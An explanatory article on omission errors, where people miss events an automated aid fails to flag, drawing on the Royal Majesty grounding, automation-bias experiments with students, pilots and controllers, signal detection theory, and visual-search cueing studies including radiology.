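# Omission errors: how people miss what an automated detector fails to flag

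## What an omission error is

An omission error is a person's failure to notice or act on an event because an automated aid did not flag it. The aid may be an alarm on a ship's bridge, a warning panel in a cockpit, or software that draws boxes around possible vehicles in an aerial photograph. Every such aid misses some events, and designers usually count on a human supervisor to catch them. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have been measuring how well people do this since the early 1990s. An aid can improve a crew's overall results and still make the crew worse at catching the aid's mistakes, so researchers need to measure the two separately.

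### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

At 22:25 on 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. Its officers thought it was in the deep-water traffic lanes, about 17 miles from its actual position. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

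About 52 minutes out of port, the cable to the ship's satellite navigation (GPS) antenna came apart at its connector. The GPS receiver then fell back on dead reckoning, which estimates position from the last known fix and the ship's heading and speed, without accounting for wind or current. The receiver chirped for one second, displayed two small codes, SOL and DR, on a three-inch-high screen in the chart room behind the main console, and marked its outgoing data as invalid. STN Atlas, the autopilot's manufacturer, had not programmed it to recognize that mark. The autopilot therefore kept steering by the estimates, and the map on the radar display kept showing the ship on its track, while an east-north-easterly wind pushed the ship steadily west.

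The officers trusted a safeguard in the autopilot, which kept its own dead-reckoning position and sounded a loud alarm whenever this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. When the GPS signal had degraded on earlier voyages, the alarm had usually gone off and the radar map had jumped about. This time both positions came from the same gyrocompass and speed log. Both were wrong, but they agreed almost exactly, so the alarm never sounded.

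The officers had other evidence available. A Loran-C receiver, which finds position from land-based radio stations, was near the GPS receiver and showed the ship's true position after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with a ship that must by then have been more than ten miles off track. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking. The officers normally set the depth sounder's alarm to go off with less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but it was set to zero, the harbour setting. At 3 metres it might have warned them 40 minutes before the grounding.

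The officers also missed or ignored signs at sea that the ship was off course. The chief officer took a radar echo for the buoy at the entrance to the traffic lanes because it appeared when and where he expected it from the map. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck. His relief, the second officer, never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights where there should have been none and later, minutes before the grounding, blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged both reports but did not act on them.

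The NTSB wrote that the officers were "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display". It listed their overreliance on the automation first in its probable cause, along with the owner's failure to train them, the design of the bridge system, and the second officer's inaction.

Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, retold the voyage from the crew's side and objected to explaining it by the crew's shortcomings. They distinguish data that were available from data that a busy person could observe. The officers looked at the GPS receiver every hour, but they did so to read the position, and the warning codes were about a sixth the size of the figures around them. Comparing two sets of coordinates by eye, without plotting both, is hard mental work. In their account, each decision made sense to the person who made it. That is persuasive for the open-ocean part of the voyage, and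 the NTSB's own criticism of the equipment supports it. It is less persuasive for the last evening, when the second officer reported a buoy he had not seen, although the company's bridge guide told officers to call the master if an expected mark failed to appear. Lützhöft and Dekker generously suggest that to him the buoy may simply have stood for a position the ship had passed.

### Omission, commission and the names for their cause

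The standard definitions come from *Automation*, Linda Skitka's final report to NASA on research conducted with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. The Royal Majesty's officers made this error when they assumed their position reading was accurate because no alarm sounded. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's advice without checking it against the other instruments, or even though those instruments contradict it. An example is a pilot who shuts down a healthy engine on a false fire warning.

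The "because" in the first definition is hard to prove, since lookouts also miss things when they have no automated aid. To show that a miss is an omission error, researchers have to establish that the same person, or a similar one, would have caught the event without the aid. Investigators can't do that in an accident report because they can't rerun the voyage with the GPS receiver switched off, so research on omission errors depends on experiments.

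Skitka and Mosier treated both errors as products of automation bias, which is using an aid's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. The chief officer's buoy is a fair example, because he relied on the map to identify the echo. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than a stated standard requires, so that its failures go unnoticed. Someone can therefore look at the aid constantly and still show automation bias, or be complacent even though they would weigh the evidence properly if they looked.

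In a 2010 review of research on automation complacency and automation bias, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that the two are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, and that both involve attention. A person with several tasks pays less attention to the one the machine seems to be handling. Omission errors belong to the overlap because a pilot who misses a fault the aid didn't flag may have stopped checking the gauge or may have assumed that no alert meant no fault, and an observer would see the same error either way. The concern also extends well beyond vehicles. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists risks to human autonomy as one of two systemic risks of general-purpose AI, alongside its effects on the labour market.

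Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, dispute that complacency is a scientific concept. It is their main example of a "folk model", an everyday explanation that passes for a scientific one. They argue that it swaps one label for another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no observation could prove it wrong, and that people apply it to situations it was never about. Their criticism has force in the case of the Royal Majesty. One can say that the officers missed the DR code because they were complacent, but the evidence that they were complacent is that they missed the code.

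Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supports constructs of this sort. They defended three: situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them), mental workload, and trust in automation. Complacency was not among them, so the reply answers the general criticism of such constructs better than the criticism of complacency in particular.

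Complacency avoids this circularity when it is defined narrowly, as a count of checks compared with a standard, because an observer can record the checks whether or not a failure follows. This definition is also close to what Dekker and Hollnagel wanted, which was less attention to inferred states of mind and more to the characteristics of performance. But someone has to set the right standard. The Royal Majesty's owner required officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, but did not say how and did not require them to compare GPS with Loran-C. The officers plotted the position hourly, as the master told them to, and always from the GPS. They fell short of the written rule, but if they had met it by plotting twice as often from the same receiver, they would have learned nothing more.

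### How a detector decides what to flag

A detector gives each item a score for how strongly it resembles a target, and flags the item if the score reaches a threshold. The flag is a cue, meaning a mark, box, alert or message that points a person to a possible target or event. For the autopilot's alarm, the score was the distance between two positions. The threshold was 200 metres, and the crew could set it anywhere from 10 to 990 metres.

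Each item is either a target or not, and the detector either flags it or does not, which gives four outcomes. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 image tiles, of which 100 contain a vehicle.

| | Detector flags the tile | Detector stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle present (100 tiles) | 80 hits | 20 misses |
| No vehicle (900 tiles) | 90 false alarms | 810 correct rejections |

The hit rate is the share of real targets flagged, here 80 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets wrongly flagged, here 90 out of 900, or 10 per cent. A lower threshold raises both. Neither rate alone shows how good the detector is, since a detector that flags every tile has a perfect hit rate.

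Signal detection theory, the mathematics that psychologists use for this problem, separates the quality of the detector from the setting of its threshold. It assumes, in its simplest form, that the scores of targets and of non-targets each follow a bell curve, with the same spread, and that the targets' curve lies higher up the scale. The function z turns a proportion into a distance along such a curve, in standard deviations from the middle: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Two quantities follow:

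d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves and measures how well the observer separates targets from non-targets. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the observer requires before calling something a target, measured from the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means the observer is biased against calling something a target, and a negative c means the opposite. For the detector in the table, d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12, and c = −½(0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22, so it is slightly biased against flagging.

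If an engineer lowers the threshold until the hit rate is 90 per cent, the curves do not move, so d′ is still 2.12 and the false-alarm rate rises to 20 per cent. Misses fall from 20 to 10, false alarms double from 90 to 180, and c becomes −0.22. Raising the hit rate to 99 per cent leaves one miss but produces about 522 false alarms among the 900 empty tiles. Only a detector with a larger d′ could reduce misses without adding false alarms. Changing the threshold also doesn't help when the score carries no information. On the Royal Majesty the two positions were nearly identical, so the alarm would presumably have stayed silent even with a threshold of 10 metres.

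The same two measures describe a human observer alone and a person and a detector working together. Compliance means responding when the detector gives a cue, and reliance means behaving as if nothing is wrong while it is silent. Misplaced compliance produces commission errors, and misplaced reliance produces omission errors.

### What the person can still catch

The 20 vehicles that the detector missed are uncued targets, which are real targets without a mark. Whether anyone finds them depends first on what the person can see. With no aid, the person searches all 1,000 tiles. A designer can show all 1,000 and mark the 170 that the detector flagged, which leaves the 20 missed vehicles in view. Or the designer can show only the 170. This is called filtering, and it removes the 20 from the search. The Royal Majesty's bridge was like the display with marks, because the alarm was an addition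 and the crew still had the Loran-C, the depth sounder and the view from the windows.

The recovery rate is the share of the aid's misses that the person still catches. In a hypothetical example, an aid marks 80 of 100 vehicles, and an analyst working without it finds 70 of the 100, including 14 of the 20 the aid misses. With the aid, the analyst confirms 76 of the 80 marked vehicles but searches the unmarked tiles less thoroughly and finds only 8 of the other 20. The total rises from 70 to 84, while the recovery rate falls from 70 per cent to 40. If the recovery rate had stayed at 70 per cent, the total would have been 90. Even an analyst who never looked at an unmarked tile would find 76 vehicles with the aid, more than the 70 found without it.

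A gain in total detections is a very poor measure of how well people find the targets that the detector missed. Cued targets are usually the majority, and a good detector improves performance on them enough to hide a large loss on the rest. The loss matters more when the uncued targets differ in kind from the cued ones, for instance when they are a type of vehicle that the detector detects poorly. Total detections can then be high even though people miss nearly every vehicle of that type.

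A low recovery rate does not by itself prove omission error, however. Detectors often miss targets that are hard for anyone, such as small or half-hidden ones, and a person might have missed those without the aid too. A fair test compares people with and without the aid on the same targets. Skitka did this with 80 students in a simulated flying task of 100 events, six of which the aid failed to announce. The aided group caught about 59 per cent of those six, while the unaided group caught 97 per cent. Over all 100 events, though, the aided group averaged more correct responses, 89 against 84.

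## Why people watch less when an aid watches for them

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, a researcher at NASA, ran the experiment with 80 students to test an assumption behind their earlier work. They had found several times that people with automated aids miss events the aids don't flag, and they had assumed that the aids were the reason, though they had not yet compared a group that had an aid with a group that didn't on the same events. The experiment supported their assumption. But the students' opinions of the aid don't fit the most natural explanation, that people trust machines too much.

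### Eighty students and an aid that sometimes stayed silent

Each student worked alone at a screen with four quadrants. In one, the student used a joystick to keep a symbol for the aircraft lined up with a target circle that kept drifting away. This tracking task was continuous and demanded the most attention. In another, a pink square representing the aircraft moved across a map. Whenever it touched a red or blue triangle, the student had to press the matching button to simulate radioing a position to a control tower. A third quadrant held gauges. When a gauge's pointer entered a red zone, the student had ten seconds to press that gauge's button, or a reset button if the gauges went into the red together. The fourth quadrant was for the aid, which displayed a message when an event occurred and recommended a response. Only half the students had the aid.

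After two practice runs with feedback, everyone completed eight runs of 8 minutes 20 seconds, with an event every 40 seconds on average. Of the 100 events, the aid announced 88 correctly, gave a wrong instruction on six, and displayed nothing on the other six. The experimenters had told the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always right, so the students knew which source to trust and only had to look at it. When the aid displayed nothing, pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as noticing the event, so a miss meant that the student had done nothing.

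Of the six events the aid failed to announce, people with the aid missed 2.44 on average and people without it missed 0.18. The gap is about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Skitka also gives each group's score on the 88 correctly announced events and on all 100, so subtraction shows where the aid helped and where it hurt.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid | Difference |
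|---|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid announced correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 | −3.9 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

Subtracting the unaided students' other scores from their total leaves about six on the wrong instructions. This score is nearly perfect because nobody gave them a wrong instruction to follow.

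The aided students gained about 11 events from the aid's correct messages. They lost a little over two to its silences and nearly four to its wrong instructions, which leaves the net gain of five. Although they had reliable gauges and a warning about the aid, they averaged 88.67, only slightly more than the 88 a student would have scored by obeying every message and never looking at a gauge. They corrected between five and six of the aid's 12 errors but got about five of its correct announcements wrong, so their supervision added less than one event in a hundred.

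The students also did not visibly use the attention they saved for anything else. They tracked no better than the unaided group, rated the whole session as equally difficult, and said they had tried equally hard.

### What the students thought of the aid

Too much trust does not seem to explain the misses, because the aided students thought the aid was worse than it was. It flagged 94 per cent of events, but afterwards they estimated, on average, that it had flagged about 81 per cent. They underrated the accuracy of its instructions by about the same margin. Believing that the aid missed 19 events in 100, rather than six, should have given them more reason to watch the gauges.

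The experimenters asked for these estimates only at the end, and students who had noticed the aid fail a few times may have trusted it more at the start. Even so, the result rules out the simplest version of the trust explanation, in which people stop checking because they think the machine is nearly perfect. Only three of the 40 aided students described the aid as completely reliable, and even they estimated that it had sometimes failed.

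The 81 per cent can also be read in a less flattering way. The unaided students responded correctly to about 82 per cent of the 88 ordinary events, so an aided student could have thought the aid about as good as a person, without overrating it, and left the gauges to it. Leaving the gauges to the aid was still a poor choice, because a person and an aid both watching will catch more than either alone, and the aided students did not track any better.

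Students who trusted the aid less did tend to miss fewer events. The number of events a student missed was negatively correlated with how many they thought the aid had missed (−0.32, just short of statistical significance) and with how many wrong instructions they thought it had given (−0.35). Skitka's text reverses this and reports that the students who found the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the signs of the correlations contradict that. So does another of her results: students who believed that the aid made them more accurate made more omission errors (0.44). But a correlation of −0.35 accounts for only about an eighth of the variation between students, and the group, though sceptical of the aid on average, still missed two in five of the events it did not flag.

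So the students' trust in the aid, meaning their opinion of it, was fairly low, but they relied on it heavily. Asking operators whether they trust a system may therefore reveal very little about where they look, and reminding them not to trust it may do very little to change where they look.

### Airline pilots and air traffic controllers

Results from students doing a simplified task may not apply to professionals. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. In simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed without warning, the pilots' omission rates reached 55 per cent. The study had no unaided group, so it can't show how much the automation contributed to these omissions. It does show that trained people who use such systems for a living can miss about half of the failures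 they aren't alerted to.

The same pilots also received a false alarm. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, on displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, during which the crew alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. While preparing for the flights, the pilots had heard a reminder that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

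When Mosier and colleagues asked the pilots how they had reached their decisions, many described cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. This is one reason to distrust interviews as evidence about omission errors, because a pilot who remembers a confirming instrument reading that never appeared cannot report having failed to check.

A study of air traffic controllers provides the comparison that the pilot study lacked. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots would take over some of the controllers' decisions. An aid warned the controllers of conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft on course to come too close together. In one experiment the aid was reliable, and the controllers performed better and had a lower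 mental workload with it. In the other the aid was inaccurate and missed one particular conflict, which the controllers were better at detecting when they worked without the aid.

Eye-movement data showed that the controllers who missed the unannounced conflict had looked at the radar less, which may be why they missed it. This is the most direct evidence so far that an aid can draw a professional's eyes away from the raw data, though the causation could run partly the other way, since a controller who begins to suspect a conflict will naturally look at the radar more. The result also concerns a single conflict, so it is weak evidence of how large the loss would be across many.

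In 2001, Scott Galster and Parasuraman reported a similar loss among general aviation pilots qualified to fly on instruments, who detected fewer engine malfunctions when an automated system monitored the engine than when they monitored it themselves. Together with the controllers' results, this makes it unlikely that the students' result was specific to students or to one simulated task.

### Looking without noticing

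People can miss automation failures even when the information they need is where they are already looking. In a 1997 study by Jacqueline Duley and colleagues, people steered by hand in a simulated flying task while automation monitored a set of gauges. The researchers superimposed the gauges on the steering display so that people didn't have to look away from steering to see them, but people still missed failures of the automation.

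This result is compatible with the controllers' eye movements because the two concern different steps in detecting an event. A person has to look at the information, then read the gauge, compare it with what it should show, and decide whether the difference matters. The controllers who missed the conflict had looked less. Duley's participants could hardly avoid looking, but they seem to have skipped the reading and comparing. Drivers do something similar when they keep their eyes on the road but arrive home with no memory of the last few junctions.

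This is a problem for the narrow definition of complacency as too few checks. Counting glances would have revealed the controllers' lapse but not that of Duley's participants, who looked as often as they should have. For the same reason, workplaces can't rely on eye tracking, or a log of which images an analyst has opened, as proof that someone has checked the material.

### Effort, authority and responsibility

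Skitka and her colleagues proposed several reasons why people might leave the watching to a machine, which Skitka discussed in the interview with Aviation Today. One is that checking takes mental work, which people avoid when a machine can do it for them. Another is that people treat a computer as a greater authority than themselves. A third is that they treat it as a teammate and leave part of the job to it, as they do with human colleagues.

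Psychologists call the last of these habits social loafing, and the evidence for it in people includes an experiment on a task much like watching for uncued targets. In that 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, which Skitka cites, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. Only results with automated aids can show whether people also loaf when they share a task with a machine.

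The idea that people watch less to save effort fits the controllers best. With a reliable aid their workload fell, and with an unreliable one the controllers who missed the conflict were those who had looked at the radar less. The students fit less well, because those with the aid reported as much effort as those without it. But the questionnaire asked whether they had tried to improve their tracking and respond faster, not whether they had scanned the gauges between messages. A student can try hard to respond quickly to messages and never look for an event that comes without one. Duley's result is harder to explain. When the gauges are overlaid on the steering display, looking at them takes almost no effort, so if people were only avoiding the effort of looking, the misses should have disappeared. Saving effort can still explain the misses if that effort includes interpreting what they see.

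That broader version is close to the idea in Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), that tasks compete for a person's attention. On this view, people can watch less without being lazy. The student's joystick needs constant correction and the gauges appear to be taken care of, so the student attends to the joystick. This is sensible until the aid fails while nobody is watching the gauges.

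Authority explains commission errors much better than omission errors. The students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although they knew that the gauges contradicting the instructions were always right. Deference to a machine could plausibly explain this. But a silent aid gives no instruction to defer to. Authority can explain omission errors only if people take the silence as a judgement that all is well, which may be true but needs separate evidence.

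The pilots' answers weaken the authority explanation even where it seems strongest. They did not believe that a fire message outranked the other instruments, since they wrote afterwards that it should not. Some also falsely remembered that the instruments had agreed with the computer, which suggests that they never experienced a conflict between the two. This looks less like obedience than like failing to check the instruments and later reconstructing what they had shown.

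The evidence for shared responsibility comes mostly from what people reported about themselves. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Pilots who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other cues, and they made fewer errors.

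But neither result establishes cause and effect. The students filled in the questionnaire after the session, and someone who has just missed half the events the aid didn't flag may decide that watching the gauges was the aid's job. The pilots who felt accountable may have been careful people who would have checked more and erred less anyway. Mosier and colleagues also tried to produce the feeling by making some pilots accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. They found the link with pilots' own sense of accountability in an analysis after the fact, which is weaker evidence than the experimental comparison. Adding a second crew member is the obvious way to vary how far people share a job, but it made no difference to omission errors in Skitka's later experiment with students.

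Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency depends on how many other tasks a person has. This is also evidence against shared responsibility as the main cause, because a person who only supervises the aid can leave the job to it as easily as a busy person can. The finding is what we would expect if the tasks compete for attention.

The best-supported explanation of omission errors is that people with other things to do give less attention to whatever the aid appears to be handling. This affects both where they look and how carefully they take in what they see. Feeling that the job belongs to the aid probably makes this worse in some people. The two causes are hard to separate in practice, because handing over a responsibility is one of the most common ways to save effort. Deference to the machine is mainly a factor in commission errors.

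### Whether the participants were simply not trying

Most experiments that find automation bias use students or paid volunteers, who lose nothing when they miss a gauge reading. Perhaps they take shortcuts only because they are bored, and people who cared about the outcome would watch properly.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) provides the best recent support for this objection. Ziadeh and Knoche wanted to explain why studies of AI recommendations contradict one another. Nine of the studies they collected found automation bias and four did not. Of those nine, five had recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for short tasks, to make judgements in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more had used people with relevant training, such as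 medical students, on tasks that were not part of their work. Three had tested experts on tasks they perform in their work and found much weaker evidence of the bias. (The groups add up to ten studies, not nine, so the counts are approximate.) All four studies that found no bias had used experts on suitable tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that much of the bias may come from participants who have no incentive to examine the recommendations.

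The pattern is suggestive, but the survey compares different studies, and those that found bias also differed in other ways. Most of them asked for predictions about the future, which are harder to make and tend to increase reliance on an AI. The evidence is also limited because only 12 of the survey's 41 papers tested the experts for whom the system was intended.

Skitka's experiment partly addresses the objection. Her unaided students were also taking part for course credit, with the same dull task and no stake in it, yet they caught 97 per cent of the events that the aided students so often missed. Low motivation alone therefore cannot explain the gap. It may still contribute, if people who don't care much about a task are quicker to stop watching when an aid gives them the chance. The students' results can't exclude that possibility.

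The results from professionals make it less likely that the narrower claim is the whole story. Experienced controllers, working in a simulation of their own job, still did worse with the imperfect aid on the conflict it failed to flag. Pilots missed 55 per cent of one set of events and students missed 41 per cent of another, so pilots seem no less prone to omission errors, though the different events make the comparison rough. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, and simple practice did not remove it. It is a fair objection that nobody dies in a simulator, but pilots there also have every reason to expect that something will go wrong, which should make them more watchful than they are after many uneventful flights.

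The two sets of studies also examine different tasks, which probably explains much of the disagreement. In the studies that Ziadeh and Knoche surveyed, the AI typically recommends an answer about a patient or document that is already in front of the person. Expertise offers protection there because an expert can look at the case, form an opinion and reject a bad recommendation. A person supervising a monitoring aid first has to decide to look, and knowing how to interpret a radar picture does not help with the parts they never examine. Ziadeh and Knoche describe a version of this problem, in which mental fatigue can lead people searching through text, images or video to review only what the AI has highlighted.

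The 1998 study had already tested their proposed cause, a lack of incentive, on professional pilots and found no support for it. If pilots missed failures because nothing depended on catching them, making them accountable for their performance should have made them watch more closely, but it did not. An experimenter's instruction may, however, be too weak a substitute for the prospect of a real accident to settle the matter.

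## How a cue in one place hides a target in another

The students and the air traffic controllers missed events that their aids had not announced. In an image, people can also miss a target because the aid has marked something else. An analyst who opens an aerial photograph with one box on it has to judge the box and search the rest of the photograph, and the box affects how thorough that search is.

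### Where the target gets lost

A coloured box stands out from its surroundings, so the analyst usually looks there first. The analyst judges whether the object inside it is a vehicle, then decides whether to search the rest of the image and for how long. Researchers call it a search error if the analyst never looks at an unmarked vehicle elsewhere in the image, and a recognition error if the analyst looks at it briefly without realising what it is. Kundel and colleagues drew this distinction in a 1978 study of radiologists. Analysts can make search errors by stopping too soon, among other causes.

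A simple model shows why deciding to stop is the difficult part. In this model, people inspect objects one at a time until they find the target. If there are n objects, each takes T seconds to inspect, and confirming the target and responding takes a seconds, an unaided search takes a + nT/2 seconds on average, because people find the target about halfway through. A cue that is always right shortens this to a + T, because people inspect only one object. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, tested such cues with a headset that overlays graphics on the wearer's view of a room. With an arrow that always pointed to the target, people found it in about 5 seconds instead of 10.

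If there is no target, the searcher in the model inspects every object, which takes a + nT seconds. In practice, people seldom manage to inspect them all, partly because they don't clearly remember where they have already looked. They stop when they judge that more searching is not worth the time, and a cue can influence that judgement.

### A red circle around the wrong letter

Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, examined the decision to stop searching. They analysed results from 163 people, nearly all tested online. On each trial, participants saw 12 rotated letters in grey noise that imitated breast tissue in a mammogram, and had to say whether one was a T or all were Ls. A third of the 300 trials contained a T.

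One group saw no cues. The other two groups sometimes saw a red circle around one of the letters. If the display contained a T, a circle always appeared. It surrounded the T 75 per cent of the time in one group and 25 per cent of the time in the other, and otherwise it surrounded an L. If the display contained no T, a circle appeared around an L half the time. The experimenters told both groups that saw circles that the circles would mark the T only some of the time, but did not say how often. Apart from the circles, all three groups saw the same images.

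| | No circles | Circle on the T 25% of the time | Circle on the T 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the T, circle on the T | – | 84% | 89% |
| Found the T, circle on an L | – | 62% | 42% |
| Found the T, all trials with a T | 63% | 67% | 78% |
| Overall d′ | 2.12 | 2.53 | 2.87 |
| Time to answer "no T" correctly, circle on an L | – | 4.51 s | 3.28 s |
| Time to answer "no T" correctly, no circle | about 4.4 s | 4.43 s | 3.53 s |

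With the more predictive circles, people missed 58 per cent of the Ts when the circle was on an L, compared with 37 per cent for people who saw no circles. With the less predictive circles, they missed 38 per cent, practically the same as with no circles.

Yet the group with the more predictive circles did best overall. Of every 100 Ts, 75 had a circle, and the circles raised the share of these that people found from 63 to 89 per cent, a gain of about 20 Ts. On the other 25, the recovery rate fell by a third, from 63 to 42 per cent, a loss of about five. The net gain of about 15 Ts raised the overall hit rate from 63 to 78 per cent. False alarms did not increase, so d′ rose from 2.12 to 2.87.

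The circles were a weak detector, with a hit rate of 75 per cent, a false-alarm rate of 50 per cent on empty displays, and a d′ of only 0.67. They still helped because people could quickly check a circled letter and reject it if it was an L.

Whether the circles help or hurt overall depends on how often they are right. If people kept searching as the 75 per cent group did, the circles would have to mark the T about 45 per cent of the time for them to do as well as with no aid. People given poor circles searched more carefully than the 75 per cent group, but they had never had good ones. The risk is greater when people have come to rely on a detector that does well on one kind of image and then use it on another kind on which it does badly.

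### Why they stopped early

When a display had no T and a circle was on an L, people in the 75 per cent group, whose circles were more predictive, answered "no T" 1.17 seconds sooner than people without circles. Ending a search sooner than one otherwise would is called early quitting. People without circles took 1.18 seconds longer to decide that a display had no T than to find one, and in the simple model this difference is the time it takes to inspect half the letters. The 75 per cent group saved almost the same amount of time, so they may have left about six of the 12 letters unchecked. This is a rough estimate, because the people without circles probably did not check every letter either.

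The circle did not seem to cause misses by holding people's attention. People who found a T outside the circle took 3.39 seconds, not significantly longer than the 3.27 seconds in the group without circles. Moher and colleagues had expected the circled letter to slow people down, and suggest that a circle may get people to start searching sooner, which would offset the time lost on the wrong letter. They did not track eye movements, so they could not tell how many of the missed Ts people had looked at.

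Most of the speed-up did not depend on seeing a wrong cue. On displays with no target and no circle, the 75 per cent group was already about 0.85 seconds faster than the group without circles. A circle on an L made them only another quarter of a second faster. So a wrong cue did make people quit earlier, as the study's title implies, but working with a good aid had already made them quicker to give up. Moher and colleagues acknowledge both effects.

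Stopping sooner was a fairly reasonable response to the circles. Over the 300 trials, each person in the 75 per cent group saw 125 displays with a circle on an L. Only 25 of those (20 per cent) had a T somewhere else, compared with a third of displays overall. In the other group, 75 of 175 such displays (43 per cent) had a T somewhere else. A circled L therefore made a T less likely than usual for the first group and more likely than usual for the other.

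The participants had a good idea of how likely a T was to be elsewhere when the circle was on an L. When asked, the two groups gave average answers of 23 and 37 per cent. Moher and colleagues give the correct answers as 12.5 and 37.5 per cent, and conclude that the first group's answer was well off. But those percentages are shares of all displays with a circle, including the ones in which it was on the T. Among displays with the circle on an L, the correct answers are 20 and 43 per cent, so both groups were close.

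If so, the early quitters understood the aid and accepted a higher risk of missing a T to save about a second per display. That is a sensible choice for someone paid to complete an online experiment. It would be a bad choice for an analyst looking for missile launchers, but the analyst might gradually start doing it for the same reason, since most images in which the detector's mark proves wrong would contain no launcher.

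People also seem to adjust very quickly, apparently within 50 practice trials with feedback. In an exploratory analysis of the first 30 trials after that practice, Moher and colleagues found that the 75 per cent group already caught only 48 per cent of Ts when the circle was on an L, against 65 per cent in the group without circles.

People may also quit early with less reason. In an experiment Moher published in 2020, people stopped searching sooner and missed more targets when a conspicuous object was present, even though it was never the target. The people with 25 per cent circles did not do this, although their circles were conspicuous too. One difference is that they had some reason to look at the circle first, whereas the 2020 object only drew attention. How the two effects are related remains unclear.

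The experiment used letters as a stand-in for real images, and it left out the common situation in which an image contains a target but the aid marks nothing. Displays without a circle never contained a T, though participants did not realise this and guessed that 18 to 27 per cent of them did. The results therefore concern only targets that people missed when the aid had marked something else.

### Less of the image, or the same image in a different way

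In 2012 Trafton Drew, Corbin Cunningham and Jeremy Wolfe tracked people's eyes during a search with red circles similar to those in the letter experiment. They modelled the circles on computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots in medical images. People looked at less of the display when the circles were there, and when a circle was on a non-target they were more likely to miss a target somewhere else. They did not finish sooner, though some displays had several circles, which makes the timing hard to interpret. The result at least allows for a second mechanism, in which people spend as long on the image but concentrate on the marked parts.

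Radiologists also searched less of the image when a commercial AI system scored suspicious regions. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 breast-screening radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without the system. Reading took about 30 seconds either way. With the AI, the radiologists spent a second longer on the area of the cancer, and their gaze covered 9.5 per cent of the breast instead of 11.1 per cent. Their accuracy, measured as the chance that they would rate a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random healthy one, rose from 0.93 to 0.97.

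Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which is true for cancers that the AI marks. But a radiologist who covers a seventh less of the breast is less likely to find a cancer that the AI does not mark. The rise in average accuracy could hide such a loss, as the rise in d′ did in the letter search.

Marks don't always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes that the researchers had placed to mark 80 per cent of the lesions. On the X-rays with a correct box, the radiologists found the lesion faster but took 4.9 seconds longer overall and looked at about 10 percentage points more of the lungs.

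Twelve of the X-rays had a lesion but no box. On these, two of the radiologists did slightly better in the session with boxes, finding eight lesions instead of seven and seven instead of five. The third, whose answers agreed with the boxes most often (on 95 per cent of all X-rays), found two instead of eight. Twelve lesions is a small sample, and the session with boxes always came first, so practice may have helped in the session without them. But practice alone is unlikely to explain a difference between two and eight. The group's total differed much less, at 17 with boxes and 20 without. The same aid can affect readers very differently, and an average can hide one who has nearly stopped finding unmarked targets.

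### Whether a cue helps people recognise what they see

A cue might only send the eyes to the right place, or it might also sharpen people's perception of whatever is there. Li, Wolfe and Hulleman separated these two effects in *Errors in Visual Search* by marking every item. In their first experiment, 20 students looked for a T among 24 letters, some of them barely visible against the background. Each display appeared twice, once with a yellow square around every letter and once without. The squares showed where the letters were but not which one was the T.

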